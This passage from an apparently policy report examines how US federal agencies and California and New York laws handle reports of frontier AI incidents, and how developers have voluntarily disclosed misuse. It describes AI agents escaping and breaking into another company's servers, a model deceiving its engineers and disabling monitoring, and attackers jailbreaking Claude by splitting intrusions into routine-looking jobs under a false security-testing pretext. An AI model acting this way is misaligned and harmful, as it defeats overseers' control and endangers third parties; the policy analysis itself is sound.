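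The rule would work less well for an escaped agent, because a company would have to report only incidents it "experienced" itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face experienced the intrusion. It would have had to report to CISA if the rule had been in force, the company had been covered, and the damage had been substantial. OpenAI would have had to report only if the escape had also seriously compromised its own systems. The victim may know very little about why the model attacked, and the developer, which has the model's records, might not have to explain.

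The proposal does suit AI incidents in one respect, because it would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability "regardless of cause". A victim would not need to show that a human had planned the attack.

It is less clear whether the rule would cover deception. If a model tricks its developer's engineers and disables some monitoring, it may have damaged the integrity of an information system "without lawful authority", as the proposed definition requires. The company's lawyers could argue that the model had permission to use the system and only misused it. The rule would not cover help with a biological weapon unless it also involved a cyber incident.

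CIRCIA also requires federal agencies to share reports. Once the rule takes effect, an agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident will have 24 hours to give it to CISA, which must then share information with other appropriate federal agencies. This would be a mandate to receive and forward reports, but only for cyber incidents.

### Biological and chemical threats

The FBI also takes the lead when someone is trying to make a weapon. It has a directorate for weapons of mass destruction and a specialist coordinator in each field office. The directorate can quickly hold a call with scientists from other agencies to judge whether a threat is credible. If it is, agents can seek a warrant, watch the suspect and make an arrest within hours.

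A developer that notices a user asking how to spread anthrax can therefore call the local FBI office. Secret Service guidance also lists Homeland Security Investigations, which handles smuggling and takes reports of people using the internet to spread arms and strategic technology. Agents at either agency would investigate the user. The laws against these weapons generally require the accused to have acted knowingly, and a company whose safeguards failed usually would not have.

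The health agencies have more power over pathogens than over instructions for making them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must tell them immediately if any go missing or escape, and they can suspend its registration. An AI company with no laboratory has no such duty to report, even if its model has just produced instructions for making one of these pathogens.

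If people fell ill, the CDC could send investigators, help identify the organism and advise doctors. The Department of Health and Human Services, its parent department, could release medicines from the national stockpile. All of this could begin within a day, but only after someone recognized the outbreak. An AI developer might be able to warn the CDC before anyone fell ill, but the CDC's rules don't require it to.

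The system for chemical emergencies is similar. A company that releases more than a set amount of a hazardous substance must immediately call the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard operates around the clock. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can send people to the scene and order the responsible parties to deal with an imminent danger. CISA used to run a program to keep terrorists from getting chemicals from industrial plants, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023. None of these bodies regulates an AI model that helps someone design a chemical weapon.

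### Three regulators that require reports

Mandatory reporting to the federal government is ordinary. Several federal regulators already require companies to report dangerous failures, including some that involve AI, but their rules can easily leave out the company that made the underlying model.

The manufacturer of a hospital device, such as one that uses a general-purpose model to read scans, must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA can also order the manufacturer to stop distributing a device immediately and tell hospitals to stop using it if the device will probably cause serious harm or death.

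The FDA can use its power to act on an AI incident only when the incident involves a medical device, which is a product its maker intends for a medical purpose. No agency clearly has the same kind of power over a frontier model. If an AI product that reads medical scans fails, the firm selling it is responsible for reporting the failure, but the developer that supplied the general-purpose model inside it usually is not. That developer may have sold the same model to a hundred other businesses.

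The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives crash reports directly from some companies that build AI. Its standing order on crashes, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. The order applies to developers of driving software as well as carmakers, so a company such as Waymo reports on a system it built itself. NHTSA can demand more information, investigate and eventually order a recall, though a contested recall takes far longer than a day. The order would not normally require a frontier developer to report on a chatbot that runs on a car's dashboard.

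Banks face the shortest of these deadlines. Since 2022, a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has suffered a computer incident serious enough to disrupt its business. Regulators can then send examiners and, if the bank's condition is at risk, issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

The banking rule also requires some suppliers to notify the banks that use them, but not the regulator, when an incident interrupts an important service for at least four hours. If a developer's model went down and several banks could no longer process payments, the developer might have to tell each bank, and each bank would decide whether its own disruption was serious enough to report. The regulators could eventually piece together what happened, but they would be relying on the banks' reports.

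A bank would probably have no duty under this rule if the model kept running and gave customers dangerous advice, because the rule concerns harm to computer systems and the information on them.

CIRCIA could connect some of these systems. Under CISA's proposal, a report to another agency would count as a report to CISA if the two agencies had agreed to share reports and their requirements were similar enough. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out that the proposal would cover many firms that already report to a regulator, including financial companies and defense contractors. The proposal would not require a report of an incident that fell outside a sector's rules and harmed no network.

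### When an AI system acts on its own

A human who broke into Hugging Face's servers would probably face criminal charges, but it is much less clear that anyone committed a crime when OpenAI's agents did it. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked former officials and lawyers whether that comparison would hold up in court.

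Prosecutors would have difficulty proving intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Justice Department policy also requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider such a charge under current law.

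Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He argued that the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, but that after several incidents, developers know what their models can do. This is a good argument that a developer has been careless, and it might help a victim who sued for damages. It is weaker as an argument for prosecution, because knowing that a model might someday attack somebody is different from knowing that it is breaking into a particular server now.

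This uncertainty matters even if nobody wants to imprison an AI researcher, because many of the FBI's strongest tools require evidence of a crime. The FBI could still open an inquiry after a breakout, and at first it could not rule out that a person had directed the AI model. But the clearer it became that the model had acted alone, the harder it might be to justify a search warrant. According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the FBI declined to comment on the OpenAI incident in July 2026, which left it unclear whether the bureau was investigating.

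The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which some of Johnson's interviewees favored, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving a crime. A company might be acting unfairly if it lets its AI agents attack other companies, or deceptively if it promises safeguards that don't work. The FTC can demand documents and eventually win an order that changes how a company operates. But its cases usually take months or years, and it would have to show that the law covers this kind of conduct.

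In another version of the San Francisco example, the company's model has been deceiving its engineers but has touched nothing outside the company's own network. The FBI has no obvious crime to investigate, the NSA has no foreign spy to track, and the FDA has no faulty product to withdraw. The FTC might ask whether the company had misled its customers, but that would not make the model any safer that day. CISA could offer help and CAISI could offer to test the model, but the company could decline both.

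The president also has emergency powers, but they are poorly suited to AI incidents. The main law on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government might again be able to use the Defense Production Act to demand information, but using it to shut down a model would invite an immediate court challenge.

A company facing a frightening failure would probably shut the model down itself, or do so if the White House asked. Federal power would matter most if the company thought the government was overreacting, or would lose its lead over rivals by stopping. Officials might then have no legal authority to order a shutdown, even if they had received a good report.

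The table shows which federal agencies have power to act on each kind of incident before CIRCIA's rule takes effect. "None clearly" means that no agency clearly has that power. The table omits products such as medical devices and cars, which have their own regulators.

| Incident | Who can investigate | Who can help limit the harm | Who can order the developer to restrict or stop the model | Developer's federal duty to report |
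|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | FBI | CISA; NSA if foreign spies are involved | None clearly | No general duty; 72 hours for some defense contractors |
| Cyberattack by a person using a model | FBI | CISA | None clearly | None clearly; some victims must report |
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | FBI | FBI before an attack; CDC or EPA after one | None clearly | None clearly |
| Loss of control that harms an outside victim | FBI, but intent is hard to prove; possibly the FTC | CISA, if the harm is to computers | None clearly; the FTC might win an order eventually | None clearly; some victims must report |
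| Loss of control with no crime or outside victim | None clearly | CISA or CAISI, only if the company agrees | None clearly | None clearly |

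## Can California and New York pass confidential reports to federal agencies?

California and New York are both allowed to send AI incident reports to the federal government, but neither is required to. Their laws set no deadline for forwarding a report and do not name a federal agency to receive it. The state rules that keep a report secret stop applying once a federal agency holds a copy. Federal law then determines who can see the report, and generally protects an account of a hacking technique better than an account of a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

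### The forwarding clauses

California's SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". After reviewing a report, Cal OES can decide not to share it with the federal government, without having to explain why.

Before forwarding a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 does not specify how much weight to give each risk, and some of these risks can be reasons to send a report as well as to withhold it. Suppose a report describes a new way to steal a model's weights. If a federal agency leaked the report, other thieves could use the method, but if Cal OES withheld it, other developers might not know to defend themselves. SB 53 also doesn't require officials to consult the developer,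 so a company might not know that the FBI has its report.

The clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it does not mention large developers' periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In the example of the San Francisco company whose model has been deceiving its engineers, Cal OES could forward the incident report but would have no express permission to forward an earlier summary in which the company had judged that risk to be low. A federal investigator would probably want to read both.

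New York's final RAISE Act is somewhat more favorable to sharing. In the New York State Senate's text, the new office in the Department of Financial Services may send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include federal agencies. Suggested factors for the office to consider include the incident's severity, whether the danger continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate. California's officials must also weigh risks to secrecy and security, but New York's office may choose whether to do so. The office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general, the only recipient specifically named in the act.

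Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York could tell a federal agency about an incident in San Francisco before California does, because New York's reporting deadline is shorter.

Both laws also let developers report under a federal standard instead of the state's. Either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so satisfies the state's reporting rule. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal agency received it, but California would not, so Cal OES could end up with less information than the federal agency.

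A designation could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. If a developer declared that it would follow a designated document, failing to do so would violate state law. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA would be a poor candidate, because its definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an adversary directed the model. Neither state is known to have designated any federal document.

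SB 53 also protects one way for information to reach federal agencies without going through Cal OES. A developer cannot punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling "a federal authority" about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The employee would still have to find a federal official who understood the problem.

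A federal contract could keep a report from reaching California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract barred a developer from disclosing failures in a military system, the Pentagon might know about an incident that Cal OES did not.

### Confidentiality in federal hands

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act exempts incident reports from its state's public records law. New York's exemption expressly continues after the office sends a report to another government body, but it applies only to New York's records law. A journalist who wants a federal agency's copy would use the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain an agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

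Forwarding a report could also weaken its protection in California, because a state agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from everyone else. California's records law makes an exception for sharing with a government agency that agrees to keep the record confidential, so Cal OES would be wise to get such an agreement first. Even with an agreement, the federal agency would still have to comply with FOIA.

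#### The general exemptions

The most useful FOIA exemption for a developer is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The exemption can still apply when a state office passes the information on, because it covers information from any "person", and courts count state governments as persons.

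Exemption 4 would probably protect details of how a company trains and monitors its models. It is less certain to protect the fact that a model deceived its engineers. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that information does not become "commercial" merely because releasing it would hurt a company's business. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A journalist might therefore receive a mostly redacted page with a sentence or two showing that something had gone wrong.

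A 1987 executive order generally requires federal agencies to notify whoever submitted confidential business information before releasing it, and it counts state governments as submitters. If the agency notified only Cal OES, the developer might have to rely on Cal OES to pass the notice on.

The report's secrecy also depends on which agency receives it. Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records, including information from a confidential source, and FOIA allows that source to be a state agency. If Cal OES gave a report to the FBI in confidence during a criminal investigation, the FBI could withhold all the information Cal OES provided. CAISI is not a law enforcement agency, so it would normally have to rely on Exemption 4.

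The Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, would also apply to a forwarded report. It covers confidential business information that employees learn in their jobs, regardless of who supplied it, and an offender can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. But the act permits disclosures that other laws authorize, and a company cannot sue under it directly. The company could ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information if it learned of the decision in time.

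None of these protections would stop a federal agency from using a forwarded report against the developer. The FTC, for example, could keep a report secret and still open an investigation because of it. Developers that worry about this may write their state reports as briefly as the law allows.

#### Protected critical infrastructure information

Congress created stronger protection in 2002 for information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and communications networks. CISA runs the program, called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. Agencies cannot release qualifying information under FOIA or state records laws. If the submitter acted in good faith, nobody can use the information directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent. Officials generally cannot use it to regulate the company that submitted it either.

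The information has to be submitted voluntarily, which under the federal test means that the federal agency did not use its own legal powers to obtain it. A report that California chose to send to CISA might therefore pass, even though SB 53 required it.

It is harder to show that a report concerns critical infrastructure. A report of a cyberattack on a power company clearly does, but a report of a model deceiving its developer inside a private network may not. The submitter must also expressly ask for protection, and it is unclear whether Cal OES could ask on a developer's behalf. A company that wanted protection would be safer sending CISA its own copy and requesting protection itself, but this would not extend the program's protection to the copy Cal OES already had.

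#### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the federal law closest to what a state would need in order to share technical warnings. It lets companies and state governments share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which include signs of an attack, weaknesses in software and methods of defeating security controls. The shared information is exempt from FOIA, and sharing it does not waive trade secret protection. Companies that follow the law's procedures are protected from lawsuits over the sharing. Regulators generally cannot use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities.

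These protections may cover only parts of a report. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, a description of the software flaw it used would probably be protected, but an account of which managers had ignored earlier warnings would not. Cal OES could separate the technical details and send them to CISA, but federal officials might then learn how the attack worked without learning why the developer had failed to prevent it.

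The law is also close to expiring. It originally ran until September 30, 2025, and Congress has since alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it for short periods. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the law for ten years, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses so quickly that defenders need to share information faster. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill included a ten-year renewal but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision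 on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He accuses the agency CISA of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration has asked for a simple extension.

If the law lapses again, information that companies and states shared under it before the lapse will stay protected. They could still share new information, but they would have to rely on the general exemptions or the critical infrastructure program to protect it.

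The table compares how these protections might apply to incidents that a state could forward.

| Incident in the report | FOIA Exemption 4 | Critical infrastructure program | 2015 law, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, followed by injury or catastrophe | Likely for technical details | Possible | Likely for details of the theft |
| Catastrophic cyberattack by an AI agent | Likely for technical details | Likely if it threatened infrastructure | Likely for the method of attack |
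| Model deceives its developer | Likely for technical details, uncertain for the deception itself | Doubtful | Possible for the method of evading monitoring |
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | Likely for details of the model's safeguards | Doubtful | Unlikely, unless the incident also involved hacking |

For a report about a weapon, the government would need a protection other than these three. The FBI can withhold law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. An agency might also be able to classify the report, which would keep it from the public but could make it harder to share with the developer's engineers.

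### California's route to Washington

California collects AI incident reports through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES leads. California's *Government Code section 8586.5* already lists the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard as members of the center, alongside state agencies and public universities.

The same section requires the center to work closely with Homeland Security's national cybersecurity center, whose work is now part of CISA. This includes sharing cyber threat information that the California center receives from private companies. Federal officials could argue that Cal OES has to share at least some of what it learns from an AI report about a cyberattack. SB 53 gives that argument some support because it does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

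Cal OES could reply that SB 53 deals specifically with AI incidents and makes forwarding optional, and that the center must preserve business confidentiality whenever it shares information. No known court decision settles the point. The argument against Cal OES would help federal officials get a report about a biological weapon only if the report also contained information about a cyber threat.

A federal official who works in the center may still be unable to open the reports. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports related to the internal use of frontier models to people with a specific need to know. That rule appears to cover the San Francisco company's report, because the company was running the deceptive model internally. The FBI's representative would first have to know that the report existed, and might then have to persuade Cal OES of a need to read it.

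The center's daily work also relies mainly on state agencies. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) names the center's "core four" partners as Cal OES, the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. It reports stronger collaboration with the FBI and Homeland Security, including on intelligence reports. But the center still had difficulty setting up comprehensive information-sharing agreements as it tried to map the computer systems that California depends on. The report mostly covers the year to June 2024, before SB 53, so it shows how the center handles ordinary cyber threats but not AI reports.

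California could also use its fusion centers, which are offices where state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies. Many fusion centers have staff from Homeland Security or the FBI. According to Techwire, California's cybersecurity center may begin its response to an incident through one of five regional fusion centers. The cybersecurity center already shares data on cyber incidents with them.

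Cal OES is well placed to connect the two systems. According to a California Senate budget document, Cal OES oversees both the cybersecurity center and the State Threat Assessment System, the state's network of fusion centers. If a developer reported that someone had used its model to plan an anthrax attack, Cal OES could ask the regional fusion center to bring in local police and the FBI. A fusion center would be less useful for judging whether a model had deceived its developer, since fusion center analysts mostly work on crime and terrorism.

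### New York's route to Washington

New York has similar organizations, but they will not be the first to receive its AI reports. The State Police run a fusion center, the New York State Intelligence Center, near Albany. In 2022 the state opened a Joint Security Operations Center in Brooklyn, where state, city and federal officials can share information about cyber threats. The state's homeland security division works with both.

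The Department of Financial Services, which will receive the reports, regularly works with federal banking regulators. That could help if an AI incident disrupted a bank, but banking regulators would have little use for a report about a model that had escaped from a test. For such a report, the new office would need to contact the FBI or CISA itself, or go through another part of the state government.

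The office has time to prepare before January. Public.Law's copy of the act lets it consider further requirements on subjects including "sharing plans and protocols", though whose plans these would be is unclear. The office could perhaps require developers to explain how they would share information after an incident, but it cannot make a federal agency keep someone available to receive that information.

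Neither state is known to have published an agreement with a federal agency that covers frontier AI incidents. A confidential agreement could exist, or officials could call people they already know. States often cooperate with federal agencies voluntarily, for example by notifying the CDC of certain diseases. But without an agreement, officials may have to decide during an emergency which agency to call, how to send the report securely and who may read it.

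Outsiders will find it hard to check how well this forwarding works. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to say in its annual reports how many incident reports it forwarded, how long that took or whether any federal agency replied.

### Could Congress require states to forward reports?

Under the Supreme Court's "anti-commandeering" rule, the federal government cannot order states to pass laws or make state officials run a federal program, so Congress could not make Cal OES investigate AI incidents for the federal government. It is less certain whether Congress could make Cal OES hand over reports it already has.

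The Court applied the rule to state and local officials in *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act, a federal gun law, had required local law enforcement chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. Two sheriffs sued, and the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could not force them to do this work, even though it was temporary and left them no policy decisions to make.

The federal government's lawyers had pointed to other laws under which state officials supply information to the federal government, including one that requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion did not rule on these laws because they raised a different issue from forcing state officials to administer a federal program. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court had not decided whether Congress could impose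 "purely ministerial reporting requirements" on state and local authorities.

The Court has since answered part of that question in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), which upheld a requirement that state courts send the Interior Department copies of certain adoption orders involving Native American children. The majority relied on early federal laws that had given state courts similar record-keeping tasks. The ruling helps Congress's case but does not settle it, because Cal OES is part of the state's executive branch rather than a court.

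A federal law that only required Cal OES to send CISA an unaltered copy of each incident report would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge, because the task would cost little and require no judgment. If the law also made Cal OES question the developer, assess the danger or keep staff on call for CISA, the duties would look much more like the background checks in *Printz*.

Lower courts have disagreed about a related federal law, which stops state and local governments from forbidding their employees to share immigration information with federal officials. A federal appeals court rejected New York City's challenge to it in 1999, but a federal judge in San Francisco found it unconstitutional in 2018. That law does not order states to send reports, but the dispute suggests that litigation over a forwarding requirement could last years. California could also repeal its own reporting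 law, leaving Cal OES with no new reports to forward.

Congress could instead offer states money on the condition that they forward reports, though a state could turn the money down. The condition would fit naturally in the federal cybersecurity grants that California already receives. Its terms would have to be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and the amount at stake could not be so large that a state had no real choice.

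Federal prosecutors may be able to get an individual report without any new law. A grand jury can subpoena records from a state agency, and a state confidentiality law does not automatically defeat the subpoena. But a subpoena is a poor way to get an early warning, because prosecutors would need to be investigating a possible federal crime and to suspect that the report existed.

Congress could avoid the anti-commandeering problem by requiring developers to report directly to a federal agency, because the rule protects states and not private companies.

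## How have developers told federal authorities about misuse without a duty to do so?

Frontier developers sometimes tell federal authorities about misuse of their models even though no law requires it. In the best-documented case, Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers were using its Claude models to break into other organizations. Anthropic shared information with the US government but has not said publicly which agency it told, or when. Accounts from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are mostly just as vague. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different kind of voluntary warning, about encryption weaknesses they had found themselves. Federal privacy law also limits what companies can hand over about their users.

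### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, automated monitoring at Anthropic flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. The company investigated over the next ten days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labeled GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

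A person picked each target. The attackers' software then divided the intrusion into small jobs for Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and each job looked routine on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one sequence the company described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for no more than ten minutes. The operator still had to approve the attack and choose which data to steal. Claude also invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

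Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, according to the hearing record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic linked the hackers to China through their disguised network, their choice of targets and their working hours, which matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

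#### Who did Anthropic tell?

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and "coordinated with authorities". It did not name the authorities or say when it first contacted them. Graham's written testimony confirms that the US government received information about the threat. Anthropic also gave technical signs of the attack to partners, including rival developers with which it has agreements to share such information.

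Anthropic published its report on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the activity. If federal officials heard about the activity during the investigation, they had roughly seven weeks to act before the public found out. Anthropic did not describe what, if anything, they did in that time. It had already closed the accounts, so the government could probably have helped most by looking for the same hackers elsewhere.

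The number of American targets is also unclear. Graham's written testimony refers to systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies, while Representative Seth Magaziner described an attack on US organizations.

No known law required Anthropic to report the campaign. California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, and stealing data from a few organizations would probably have fallen far short of its definition of a catastrophic risk anyway.

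#### Criticism and the response in Congress

Some security experts wanted more technical detail so that other organizations could prepare, according to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*. Their complaint was fair, because Anthropic's 13-page report explains the attackers' methods but lists no internet addresses or malicious files that a company could search for in its own records. Outsiders also could not use the report to check whether the hackers were Chinese.

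Other critics questioned how much the attack had depended on human expertise. Anthropic's own account partly supports them, since people made the main decisions and the attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. The question matters more for judging how capable Claude was than for deciding whether to tell the government. A federal agency would want to know about a foreign spying operation even if people had done most of the work.

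On November 26 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its leaders wrote that the case showed what state-backed hackers could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". Graham appeared for the company on December 17. Members praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack, though Magaziner asked why the company had taken two weeks to notice it.

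Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank the people at the Department of Homeland Security who worked with Anthropic, and asked Graham which part of the department they belonged to. Graham replied that he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Anthropic may still have contacted the department, since Graham runs a testing team and may not handle such contacts himself. The company also could have gone to the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department. But the committee got no public answer about where the warning had gone.

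Graham also told the House Homeland Security Committee that developers and the government needed stronger channels for sharing signs of misuse, like those in critical infrastructure sectors. He wanted these channels to be fast, to handle sensitive information, and to carry warnings about what new models could do before anyone used them in an attack. Anthropic's request for a better system deserves some weight because the company had just warned the government without a formal one.

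The June 2026 executive order created one possible channel by telling the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster. The clearinghouse is supposed to find software weaknesses and ways to fix them. It would suit a company whose model had discovered a flaw in a web browser, but it is a less obvious place to report that a foreign intelligence service has been using the model.

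Developers have also continued to brief lawmakers in private. CyberScoop reported on a closed briefing for House members in 2026, which followed one that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Homeland Security Committee. Such briefings can help Congress write laws, but members of Congress can't obtain a search warrant or help a victim remove hackers from its network.

### Threat reports from other developers

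OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, some of which it linked to governments. In its October report, OpenAI said it bans accounts that break its rules and, where appropriate, shares "insights with partners". Those partners could include the FBI, or they could be only other technology companies. OpenAI did not list the cases it had taken to the government.

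Google's threat intelligence group wrote in January 2025 that it works with law enforcement "when appropriate". The group later found hackers using AI inside malicious software as well as for routine tasks such as research, a change that Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, described at the December hearing. While running, some of the new programs use a language model to write harmful code or to disguise their own code. Information about these programs would be useful to a federal agency, but it is unclear from Google's general statement about law enforcement which discoveries it passed on before publishing them.

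Microsoft was more specific about a criminal group it calls Storm-2139. Members of the group used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images. Microsoft sued, and in February 2025 it named four of the defendants. It said it was preparing criminal referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible investigations.

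Microsoft's statement of referral is the clearest in the three companies' reports. Microsoft was a victim of the thefts, had already gone to court and could identify suspects. OpenAI and Google often write about groups whose members they cannot name, in countries where American police cannot arrest them. These differences help explain why Microsoft is clearer about referral and emphasizes prosecution, while the others emphasize closing accounts.

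All three companies publish counts of government requests for their users' data, but none is known to publish a count of the misuse cases it has voluntarily referred to federal agencies. Such a count would show how common these referrals are without needing to identify a suspect or an agency.

The number of cases could be large. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse and only one, GTG-1002, to the November 2025 report. A federal office that received a full account of every such group would need enough staff to decide which were urgent.

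### Foreign copying of American models

Developers have also told the government about foreign companies copying their models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. The copier can open many accounts and collect the stronger model's answers to millions of questions, without needing to steal its weights.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful and inexpensive model, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models in this way. It also said it was working closely with the US government to protect its technology. In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to copy its models.

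Later that month, Anthropic made the more detailed accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of the copying with other developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities", the same phrase it had used for the espionage case.

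The companies have also used these complaints to argue for policy. Anthropic cited its findings on distillation to support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Graham argued for the same limits when he testified about the espionage campaign. The accusations may well be accurate, but the companies had a reason to publicize them that they would not have if, for example, an American customer had used Claude to commit fraud.

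### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

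This notice was about a capability rather than misuse. No hacker had used the models to break encryption, and there was no victim to warn. But the government needed to know that AI could now find such weaknesses, because an adversary with a similar model might find them too. The discovery would not meet the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, since it had caused no injury or catastrophe and the models had not deceived their developers.

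The companies did not name the agencies they told. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA responded with their own joint statement on December 2. They wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the federal post-quantum standards.

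The government therefore acted on a voluntary warning before the companies announced the discoveries. This is better evidence that informal notice can work than the espionage case, where nobody has described what officials did. But the NSA had decades of experience with this kind of problem, and a company reporting that a model had deceived its engineers would have no equally obvious agency to call.

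The public announcements went less smoothly. On November 30, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The NSA issued its urgent advice two days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The companies issued their December 5 statement partly to calm people down, and explained in it that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's post-quantum work.

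Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried little risk. In December, however, the companies withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. This is sensible while others are still upgrading their systems, but it means outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies told the government.

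Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, connected the companies' conduct to the White House Accord, in which he said they had committed to act responsibly and in the interest of the American people. In the remarks that Caputo and colleagues quoted, he did not say that the Accord required the companies to report such discoveries.

The table compares what the companies have said about telling the authorities.

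| Subject | Whom the company said it told | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: espionage campaign | "Authorities"; later, the US government | During the ten-day investigation; no exact date |
| OpenAI: threat reports | "Partners", where appropriate | No dates |
| Google: threat reports | Law enforcement, "when appropriate" | No dates |
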